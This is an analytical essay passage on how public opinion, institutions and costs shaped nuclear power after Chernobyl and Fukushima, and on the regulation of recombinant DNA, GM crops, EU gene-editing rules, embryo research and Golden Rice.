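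That explanation fits France better than Italy or Denmark. The Chernobyl accident happened between the two surveys, and Italy gave up its reactors after voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this the most direct case of an accident destroying nuclear power's legitimacy. In Denmark, opponents led by 16 points on Kolb's 1978–84 average, before parliament dropped nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985. Public opinion therefore seems to have preceded policy in Italy and Denmark and followed it in France.

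Public esteem for the engineers is harder to measure, because these surveys asked about nuclear power and not about the people who built it. French state engineers had authority. The national utility, Électricité de France, recruited from the same elite schools as the ministries that supervised it, and supporters presented reactors as a source of national independence and grandeur. Yet in the 1970s France had the largest anti-nuclear protests in Europe. The engineers' standing within the government probably mattered more than their popularity, since it let them keep building when many citizens objected.

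Jasper's explanation also centres on the state. His thesis, *The politics of nuclear energy in France, Sweden, and the United States*, concludes that protest had little effect in any of the three countries, and that officials recognised the economic case for or against reactors only after making the main decisions. Conflict among officials and politicians mattered more, and they fitted nuclear power into arguments they were already having. Those arguments set government against the free market in the United States, labour against capital in France, and the Social Democrats against everyone else in Sweden. French parties could therefore argue over who should own the reactors without seriously questioning whether to build them.

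### Open and closed institutions

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) gives protesters a larger role. Kitschelt asked how easily outsiders could influence a state's decisions and how well the state could carry them out. France and Sweden were equally good at carrying out their plans, though Sweden was easier to influence. The United States and West Germany were bad at carrying out nuclear policy because courts, regulators and regional governments could hold it up. This matches the outcomes well, as France and Sweden built nearly everything they planned, while the other two lost a third or more of what they had planned.

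Elizabeth Boyle's *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (1998) found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in the United States, West Germany and France, but Kolb describes very different outcomes in the French and West German courts. French law had no clear safety standard for reactors, so opponents could usually challenge only the procedure. They sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and judges dismissed or rejected nearly every case. West German law required every precaution that science and technology allowed, and left judges to decide what that meant. In 1977, judges suspended construction at four sites.

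The German courts permanently stopped only one nuclear plant, Mülheim-Kärlich. Delays did more damage to the nuclear programme, because officials spent years making each permit safe from legal challenge while costs rose and forecasts of electricity demand fell. Judges were also not fully independent of politics. They rejected anti-nuclear suits while the parties agreed about nuclear power, and began to rule in favour of opponents only after 1975, when that agreement was breaking down.

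Institutions explain why similar attitudes could have different effects, but the same country's institutions can be classified in different ways. Kitschelt considered West Germany relatively closed to outside influence, whereas Kolb gave it one of the highest scores for openness. They were measuring different things, but an analyst who already knows the outcome can too easily choose the definition of openness that fits it.

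### The cost of building

Utilities cancelled many American reactors for reasons that had little to do with protest. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) found that utilities had cancelled more than half of the reactors they ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of the cancellations came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame.

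One problem was that demand grew more slowly than American utilities expected. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue, but after the oil shocks it grew by about 3%. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which made projects that took a decade much more expensive to finance. Some builders had also started work with only a tenth of the design finished. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* gives the Shoreham plant in New York, completed after 12 years at a cost of $4.2 billion, as an example of what was then considered a success.

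These figures are also a reason to doubt Kolb's measure, which counts a planned reactor as lost whether a utility dropped it because of protesters or because its electricity wasn't needed. The 40% loss for the United States therefore overstates the effect of politics.

But cost is related to public attitudes. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) tested whether public opinion, state policy and interest groups predicted building costs and times in American states, and found that political conditions were correlated with both for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. In West Germany, a 1981 estimate cited by Kolb put the cost of nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, against 6.1 without court delays and changes in safety rules. The estimate appeared in a nuclear industry magazine, so it may well be too high. Cost also can't explain why France kept building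 reactors, because they became more expensive there too. France's state utility could continue because it had government backing, while American companies had to satisfy investors and state regulators.

### National visions of the atom

In *Containing the Atom*, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim (2009) compared the United States with South Korea, which had imported American reactors. They examined the differences through "sociotechnical imaginaries", widely shared ideas of a good society that influence a country's large technological projects.

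American officials presented the government as a responsible regulator that would keep a dangerous technology contained. South Korean leaders presented nuclear power as a way for a poor country to become rich and independent, with the state mastering foreign technology for the nation's benefit. An accident in the United States therefore suggests that the government has failed at its main task, while an accident in South Korea is a setback on the way to development. These different views of nuclear power help explain why people who know the same facts about reactors can disagree about what is at stake.

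Jasanoff and Kim's idea of a national vision is less useful for prediction. They inferred each country's vision largely from its policies and official statements, so the vision can't easily be treated as an independent cause of those policies. South Korea was also a dictatorship until 1987, and its government didn't need a persuasive vision because it could suppress protest.

Taiwan also built reactors under an authoritarian government that promised development. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how opposition to reactors there became part of the movement for democracy. The Democratic Progressive Party made that opposition part of its identity, and Taiwan's last reactor closed in 2025. In 2017, South Korea also elected a president who promised a gradual phase-out, but his successor reversed the policy in 2022. Admiration for technology under an authoritarian government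 may not last after that government falls.

### Why trust is easier to lose

Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) offers a psychological reason why one accident can outweigh years of safe operation. Slovic gave 103 college students 45 imaginary news items about a large nuclear plant in their community. The items included good news, such as careful training of staff, and bad news, such as officials hiding a problem. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated how strongly on a scale from 1 to 7.

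Bad news had much stronger effects than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was a board of local residents and environmentalists with legal power to close the plant. Slovic suggested that bad events are more visible than good ones and that people give them more weight. A day without an accident, for example, doesn't make the news and is only weak evidence that a plant is safe. He also suggested that distrust keeps people away from experiences that might correct it.

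The students were reacting to imaginary events, and Slovic couldn't make the good and bad items equally important. Hiding a safety problem, for example, is a bigger event than running a good training course. Prior attitudes also matter. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) repeated the exercise with 396 Britons, this time about genetically modified food, which many Europeans already opposed. People with firm views for or against it mostly gave more weight to news that agreed with them. But bad news still had more effect on people in the middle, so some of the asymmetry Slovic found is probably real.

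### Chernobyl as a natural experiment

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded and burned at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Radioactive material spread across Europe within days, which gave many countries the same shock at the same time. Their reactions differed, which suggests that more than the news of the danger mattered.

Neighbouring countries reacted differently to the Chernobyl accident in 1986. At Kehl, on the West German bank of the Rhine, the authorities forbade children to play on the grass, while French officials across the river said the local lettuces were harmless. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests reported in newspapers and found a surge in West Germany, a few large demonstrations in Switzerland, little change in France and none in the Netherlands. Differences in radiation dose don't explain this pattern. West Germany received a larger average dose than France, but Finland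 and Austria received more than West Germany.

Politics explains more of the difference between West Germany and the Netherlands. Weeks before the Chernobyl accident, 80,000 West Germans had demonstrated against a planned nuclear fuel plant at Wackersdorf, so the movement was already organised, and the opposition Social Democrats supported it. Regional governments could also contradict the federal government's reassurances. With an election approaching, Dutch ministers quickly postponed two planned reactors, which left protesters with little to oppose.

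Makarin and colleagues studied the effect on construction, using data from 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant. Their basic equation compares each country before and after the accident:

Growth in reactors = β × (after Chernobyl) + controls + country effect + error

β is the change in how many reactors a country added each year. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, and the controls in some versions include income per head or each country's own long-term trend. Across the full group, β was between −0.3 and −0.7. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 it was between −0.7 and −1.2. In the other 19 it ranged from about zero to −0.3.

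Despite the sudden drop, I doubt that Chernobyl stopped nuclear power in the United States. Reactors take many years to build, so the number opening in the late 1980s depended mostly on orders from the 1970s. American utilities had placed their last order eight years before the accident. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which could explain part of an immediate fall. But the equation has no unaffected countries for comparison, so its estimate of Chernobyl's effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1986, including the collapse in oil prices that year.

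The study also examines who took advantage of public fear after Chernobyl. Before the accident, donations from fossil-fuel companies were not clearly linked to how often members of the US Congress voted for nuclear power. Afterwards, members who received more of this money cast fewer pro-nuclear votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions made many more anti-nuclear speeches after the accident, while those sponsored by other unions did not. American newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles. These are correlations, and companies may have given money to politicians who were turning against nuclear power anyway. Still, they suggest that hostile public opinion had more effect when a powerful industry also stood to gain from it.

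### Closing reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima, in Japan. The German government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors only the previous autumn. Within months of the accident it closed eight of them and set a date of 2022 for the rest, although nothing had changed in the reactors themselves. France kept its reactors running. Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002, when the Greens were in government, so Fukushima revived a policy that a party and an anti-nuclear movement already supported.

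Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated the consequences in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions, then used it to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 version put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, most of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion.

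The finding that coal replaced much of the nuclear electricity is more certain than either total. The totals depend on assumptions about how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes, the monetary value of a life, and what Germany would have done without the phase-out. If the phase-out encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster, estimates that hold renewables constant overstate the harm it caused.

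Japan stopped all its reactors for inspection, and few restarted in the following years. Utilities had to buy expensive imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions but much less in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use, and then whether more of them died in very cold weather.

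They estimated 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28% of Japan's population. By comparison, they cited 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. The estimate assumes that the price rises had no other link with winter deaths. That is a strong assumption, because prices rose most in the regions that depended most on nuclear power, and official campaigns to save electricity may have made people turn down their heating regardless of price. Japan could also have subsidised heating for vulnerable people while it inspected the reactors, so caution did not have to lead to these deaths.

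### Accidents prevented and deaths from other fuels

Public concern about nuclear power may have saved lives by making reactors safer, or caused deaths by keeping more coal plants running. The second effect is much easier to measure. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity, even counting expected cancer deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The article cites a 2010 National Research Council study which found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more deaths.

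Makarin and colleagues go much further, estimating that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They multiplied 389 missing reactors by about 816,000 years of life for each, and they rightly warn readers not to take the result literally. To get 389, they assumed that every country lost reactors at the same average rate for 38 years, although France already had nearly all the nuclear power it could use. They also derived the 816,000 figure from whole plants, many of which have several reactors, so multiplying it by the number of reactors probably counts some of the benefit more than once.

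Suppose an accident like Fukushima would cost Germany €300 billion, which is more than the Japanese government expects to pay for Fukushima itself. If closing eight reactors costs €3 billion a year, the lowest published estimate, the closures are worthwhile only if those reactors together had at least a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident each year, or about 1 in 800 for each reactor. Makarin and colleagues cite a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of core damage for reactors of that generation. Five power reactors melted down in roughly 14,500 reactor-years up to 2011, which is a higher rate of about 1 in 2,900. By this rough calculation, closing working reactors while coal plants kept running was not worthwhile even at the historical rate.

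This is much weaker evidence about regulation. The risk of an accident is low partly because of safety rules, and nobody can count the meltdowns those rules prevented. At Three Mile Island the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl's reactor had serious design flaws and no comparable building, and Soviet citizens had no means of demanding one. Koomey and Hultman accept that American regulators may have gone too far in some cases after 1979 but consider some tightening clearly justified.

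Safety rules can also make accidents more likely if they stop new reactors from replacing old ones. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in democracies became almost four years older relative to those elsewhere, and that its predicted risk of an accident rose. The prediction depends only on a reactor's age and generation, so it leaves out later safety improvements. Still, the finding suggests that public concern is more useful when it leads to better reactors or stricter inspection than when it keeps old plants running or leads to their replacement with coal.

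### The revival and public opinion in 2026

The number of working nuclear reactors in the world barely grew between 1989 and 2019, from 420 to 443, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Many governments now want more reactors. In May 2025 President Trump issued four executive orders to speed up testing and licensing, with a goal of 300 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2050, as SAN reports in *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's nuclear phase-out law the same month. Italy's cabinet approved a draft law in 2025 to allow reactors again, despite referendums against them in 1987 and 2011.

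Energy shortages and climate policy are the obvious reasons for the revival of interest in nuclear power. Weibezahn (2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine and the war on Iran among the crises that brought nuclear power back into the debate. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) also connects the revival to the war on Iran. Technology companies want reactors to supply their data centres, which themselves face local opposition.

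American opinion has roughly recovered from its fall after Fukushima. In Gallup's surveys, support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then rose to 55% in 2023 and 61% in early 2025. The 2025 survey came shortly before Trump's orders, but Congress had begun to subsidise existing reactors in 2021 and 2022, when only about half of Americans were in favour of nuclear power. So opinion didn't clearly lead or follow the revival, and opinion and policy probably both responded to the same worries about energy and climate. The recovery shows that lost trust can return, though it took about 15 years, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that in many places approval never recovered after Chernobyl.

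Elsewhere, governments closed reactors after public opinion had turned in favour of nuclear power. When Germany shut its last three in April 2023, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD said giving up nuclear power was wrong. In August 2025, Taiwan held a referendum on restarting the reactor it had closed three months earlier. About three-quarters of voters said yes, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

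## Genetic engineering and embryo research since 1973

The first people to ask for limits on genetic engineering were the scientists doing it, whereas most opponents of nuclear power came from outside the industry. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues inserted foreign DNA into a bacterium, which copied it every time it divided. Biologists could now make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and some worried about what they might create by accident. A monkey virus was known to cause tumours in hamsters, and one planned experiment would have put its DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

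### The scientists' pause and Asilomar

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The group could not enforce the pause, but researchers seem to have respected it.

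About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They also ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of America's medical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations.

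Asilomar persuaded scientists and their main funder, but it did not win public consent, because nobody had asked the public for it. The organisers invited journalists but left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that took federal money. Congress considered several bills to regulate everyone else but passed none.

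### Cambridge's citizen review

The first serious public test came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban it from the city. According to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*, the city council held two crowded hearings in June and July 1976, then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of physical containment. It later extended the moratorium into early 1977.

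The council also asked for a review board. The city manager chose people with no stake in the research. In his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he rejected a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral residents. Cambridge Day describes seven members, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, none of whom had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would.

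In December the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The Cambridge City Council (1977) then passed an ordinance that made those rules binding within the city and required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. The vote was unanimous, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Vellucci voted in favor.

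Cambridge came much closer than Asilomar to winning public consent. In the summer of 1976, half the council wanted to stop the scientists despite their high standing. A group of ordinary residents with the power to recommend a ban settled the matter. Biotechnology companies such as Biogen moved into the city in the 1980s, and Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres.

Still, the review may have had little to do with that growth, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway. Harvard did not welcome local control. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* recounts how the university pressed Congress for federal standards, largely because of its quarrel with the city. No one surveyed residents before and after the review, so the evidence that they consented is limited to a change in councillors' votes and the absence of a later revolt.

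### Modified crops in the United States and Europe

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops could survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. By about 2000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight*, GM seed produced over half of America's soybeans, a quarter of its corn and more than 70% of its cotton. The worldwide area planted with GM crops had grown from 4 million acres to over 100 million in four years. In Europe, GM crops still covered only about 0.1% of farmland in 2010.

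American agencies decided between 1986 and 1992 that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests could cover GM crops, and they did not require special labels. The European Community instead passed a new law in 1990 that required an authorisation for each GM organism because of how it was made. Opponents could contest each authorisation, much as opponents of nuclear power in West Germany could contest each reactor permit.

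*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* argues that the split reflects a recent change in how Europe handles risk. Until the mid-1980s, American health and environmental rules were often stricter than European ones, so a fixed European dislike of new technology is unlikely to explain the split.

Bauer and Gaskell write in *Biotechnology* that the biotechnology industry expected regulation to be the only obstacle to selling its products, then found that public opinion was a second.

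### What Europeans thought of GM food

*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports on a 1999 Eurobarometer survey of 16,082 people in the EU's 15 member states, run for the European Commission. Respondents said whether they thought each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Most people with a consistent set of answers were supporters who saw no risk, supporters who accepted some risk, or opponents who thought the technology useless, risky and morally unacceptable.

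Among people who fitted one of these patterns, the share who opposed GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. Only 13% opposed using genetic engineering to make medicines, so Europeans were not hostile to biotechnology in general. The first GM foods offered shoppers almost no benefit, and Gaskell concluded that people accept risk when they see a substantial one.

The headline figures exclude about half the sample, which makes Europeans look more hostile to GM food than they were. Among everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while the two groups of supporters together fell from 32% to 21%. Most of the change was therefore a loss of support, and in 1999 more than half of respondents belonged to none of these three groups.

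Hostility to GM food persisted, however. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) analysed a February 2010 Eurobarometer survey with representative samples from 32 countries. Nanowerk reported that opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by three to one on average, and that supporters were not a majority in any country.

### Trust in regulators after BSE

The usual explanation is that Europeans stopped trusting their regulators. In March 1996 the British government, after years of reassuring the public, announced a possible link between bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) and a fatal human brain disease. American GM soybeans arrived in Europe that autumn. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* adds an earlier scandal, in which officials in several countries let patients receive blood contaminated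 with HIV. But the United States was one of those countries, so the blood scandal can't explain much of the difference between the United States and Europe.

In *Worlds apart*, Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999) compared European and American surveys from 1996 and 1997, along with press coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. They attributed part of the gap in attitudes to GM food to Americans' greater trust in the agencies that regulate food. Europeans and Americans differed much less in their opinion of the biotechnology companies. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* finds that both groups ranked their sources of information in a similar order, with doctors and scientists near the top and the biotechnology industry near the bottom. GM crops spread across the United States even though Americans had little trust in the companies selling them. Esteem for innovators therefore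 explains the transatlantic split poorly, and trust in regulators explains it better.

BSE is a less convincing explanation within Europe. By the end of 1999, seven EU countries had found the disease in cattle born there. Averaging Gaskell's national figures gives 51% opposed to GM food in those countries and 55% in the eight that had not yet found such cases. The table gives six examples.

| Country | Opponents of GM food, 1999 | BSE in home-bred cattle by 1999 | Commercial GM maize in 1999 |
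|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 25% | Yes | No |
| Spain | 30% | No | Yes |
| Finland | 31% | No | No |
| United Kingdom | 53% | Yes | No |
| Denmark | 65% | No | No |
| Austria | 70% | No | No |

BSE probably wasn't the main cause of European opposition to GM food. If it were, its effects should have been stronger where the disease was, or should have faded as confidence returned. Some fear could have crossed borders, since Austrians read about British cows and might have eaten British beef. But by 2010 the general crisis of confidence in technology and regulation had eased, and trust in governments and the biotechnology industry had risen since 2005, yet most Europeans still didn't want GM food. BSE may have started a distrust that outlasted it, which would fit Slovic's finding that trust is easier to lose than to regain, but it can't explain why Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed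 so much.

### Retailers, trade and farms

Supermarkets probably mattered a great deal in Britain. *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000) describes ten days of sensational headlines in February 1999 and a year in which major retailers refused to stock GM products. Gaskell traces the refusals to a small chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace. Larger rivals followed mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they thought the food unsafe. Focus group participants took the withdrawals as confirmation that they had been eating something dangerous for years. Public opinion and retailers' decisions reinforced each other, and once the shops had removed GM ingredients, a government licence had little practical effect.

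European opinion also affected North American farming through trade. In May 2004 Monsanto, the largest developer of GM seed, dropped its GM wheat. RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004) explains that American and Canadian farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. The same farmers had willingly planted GM soybeans and corn, much of which is fed to animals. Shoppers' attitudes had more influence on wheat because it is used to make bread.

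Farm structure explains some of the remaining difference between Europe and the United States. Most early GM crops were designed for large American farms growing soybeans, corn and cotton, and Europe grows few soybeans and little cotton. European farmers therefore gave up less by not growing GM crops. The technology survived in Europe as imported soybean feed for livestock, where it saved money and consumers did not see it, because EU rules don't require a label on meat or milk from animals that eat GM feed.

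Favourable public opinion seems to have allowed GM farming where farmers had a reason to want it. Spain's public was among the most favourable, and farmers in some regions had a serious problem with the corn borer, an insect that one type of GM maize kills. They began growing that maize in 1998. The Dutch and Finns were about as favourable as the Spanish but had much less use for the maize, and planted none commercially.

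### The halt on approvals and the WTO ruling

The EU stopped approving new GM products after October 1998, though no law required it to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Together they had enough votes to block approvals in the Council, where national ministers decide.

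Public opinion fits this division fairly well. In Gaskell's survey, opposition to GM food averaged 66% in the five blocking countries and 46% in the other ten. The survey took place a few months after the declaration, so official hostility may have influenced the answers. Voting rules also magnified the effect of hostile opinion, because five governments could block approvals in all fifteen countries, including the Netherlands and Spain.

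The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. *Seeds, food and trade wars* compares polls from both sides and finds little evidence that the case was a clash between two publics. It suggests that interest groups with a stake in biotechnology did more to inflame the dispute than differences in public opinion did.

In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unlawfully halted approvals of GM products between 1999 and 2003, and that several member states had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. The EU had already resumed approvals in May 2004, after passing new labelling rules, but mostly for imports. In 2015 the EU let member states ban GM cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half did so. Despite the ruling, European farmers still grew almost no GM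 crops.

### The EU law of 2026

Newer methods such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR can make small changes to a plant without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM law covered these methods. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to EU GM regulation in three decades.

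The regulation creates two categories of plant. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains that plants in the first have a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding, and that regulators will treat them like conventional plants once they have checked this. Plants in the second have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't enter the first category. Those were the main traits of the GM crops that Europeans rejected in the 1990s.

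The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, so growers remain under the old rules until then. The campaign group GMWatch reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia has challenged the regulation before the Court of Justice, and that a German organic breeding association and others have challenged it before the EU's General Court.

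One objection is that shoppers will no longer be able to choose. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the Austrian industry group for GM-free food, complains in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that the regulation drops labelling and traceability for most of these products. The group has a commercial interest, but Gaskell's research gives the complaint some support, because he considered the lack of labels and choice a crucial reason for hostility in 1999.

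Consumers also may not share the EU's distinction between small and large genetic changes. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments* cites an earlier comparison in which 53% to 77% of Americans accepted gene transfers between plants, depending on how the transfer worked, compared with 18% to 38% of people in France. These figures are old, and the reaction to actual products may be milder. But the EU changed its law mainly because of scientific progress and worries about competitiveness, without first winning public support for GM food, so any growth in support after 2028 will have followed the policy.

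### Embryo research in Britain and Germany

Two European countries differed over embryo research, though they later held similar views of GM food. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, and researchers wanted to study the extra ones.

The British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a licensing authority set up by law, and making unlicensed research a crime. Around day 14 the primitive streak appears, a thickening that marks the beginning of the body's layout, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

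Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The Act adopted the 14-day limit and created an authority to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. Doctors and embryo researchers had to be a minority of the authority's members. Scientists could create embryos for research, but each project needed a licence and had to serve one of a few purposes, such as treating infertility or detecting genetic disorders.

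Germany's Embryo Protection Act, also passed in 1990, protects an embryo from the moment of fertilisation. Anyone who uses one for a purpose other than its own preservation can go to prison. Fertilising an egg for any reason except to start a pregnancy in the woman who produced it is also a crime. In 2002 Germany allowed scientists to import some embryonic stem cells, but only from lines that already existed abroad.

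In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff compares Britain, Germany and the United States and explains their differences through "civic epistemology", the ways a country's public expects officials to test and justify what they claim to know. In Britain, people tend to rely on experienced public servants and on practical agreement about observable facts. Warnock was a trusted figure, and scientists could see the primitive streak through a microscope. German institutions reason more from legal principle. The constitution begins with human dignity, and memories of Nazi medicine made officials unwilling to leave any form of human life without clear legal protection.

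Jasanoff's account explains why both countries could regard their laws as responsible. It is less clear that civic epistemologies caused the laws, because she infers those epistemologies partly from debates like these. Germany's constitutional court had also ruled in 1975 that unborn life was protected, and that ruling might have led to a prohibition whatever the public expected of experts. The British approach also depended on which experts people had reason to believe. Officials' assurances that beef was safe were discredited in 1996, and three years later the British were slightly more hostile to GM food than the Germans.

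### Did strict licensing make Britain more permissive?

Britain's system for embryo research is one of the world's most closely regulated and also one of the most permissive. A common explanation is that the regulation made the permissiveness possible. On this account, a firm limit reassured people that allowing one experiment would not mean allowing every experiment, and the licensing authority gave them someone to hold responsible. In Scharpf and Schmidt's terms, Britain gained legitimacy from an open and accountable process as well as from the promised medical results.

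The votes in Parliament partly support this. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but supporters of research used parliamentary procedure to block it. Later that year two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected laboratories and showed how the Warnock scheme might work. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research under licence.

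Votes for research rose by almost 300 while votes against fell by only 45, so most of that change did not come from opponents changing their minds. Many of the new supporters had not voted in 1985 or had entered Parliament since. Scientists and patients' groups had also campaigned hard in the meantime. A few days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease. Members of Parliament therefore had a new medical benefit to consider as well as a new system of control.

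Later events fit the argument better. Parliament extended the permitted purposes of embryo research to include stem cell research in 2001, and in 2015 it allowed an IVF technique that uses a small amount of DNA from a third person. In both cases, supporters could point to a regulator with years of experience. But success may have made both the regulator and the research more popular, so these cases are not conclusive evidence for the argument.

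Other cases suggest that strict licensing is neither necessary for research to go ahead nor enough to reassure the public. The United States has no national licensing system for embryo research, and privately funded scientists in many states can do it with fewer restrictions than in Britain. Since 1996, however, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and a trusted licensing system might have made public funding easier to defend. GM food is the clearest case where licensing was not enough. Europe required a separate authorisation for every GM product from 1990, but the system neither reassured the public nor produced many approvals.

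Three differences between the British embryo authority and the EU's GM system probably mattered. The authority could grant approval without the votes of hostile governments. Its work offered infertile couples the chance of children, whereas GM food offered shoppers little. And people who objected to IVF did not have to use it. The body that passed Cambridge's ordinance could also approve research on its own authority. A strict rule seems most likely to enable a technology when it settles the conditions for approval and people can see what they gain. The German law was just as strict and visible, but it prohibited the research instead of setting conditions for approving it.

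### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

Opponents of GM crops in rich countries mostly gave up cheaper food or higher farm profits, but the possible loss in poor countries was much larger. Golden Rice, for example, contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and makes them more likely to die from infections. *Time* magazine put one of the rice's inventors, Ingo Potrykus, on its cover in July 2000, but his fame did not get the rice approved.

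Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what the delay had cost India. They used a real option model, which economists apply to decisions that are hard to reverse. If new information may arrive, waiting has some value, so a government should approve a technology only when its benefits exceed its costs by a margin. In simplified form, it should approve when:

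B > h × C

B is the yearly benefit of approval, mainly better health. C is the yearly cost as the government perceives it, including trouble from opponents. The hurdle h is greater than 1 and rises with uncertainty. A government that keeps waiting must therefore believe that C is at least B divided by h. With invented figures, a yearly benefit of $300 million and a hurdle of 1.5 would imply a perceived cost of at least $200 million a year.

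For India, Wesseler and Zilberman found that the perceived cost had to be at least $199 million a year over about a decade to explain the delay. They put the health loss at around 1.4 million years of life. The dollar figure is the size of the political and other costs that would make the government's inaction rational, not money that anyone spent, and they treat it as a measure of the opposition's power.

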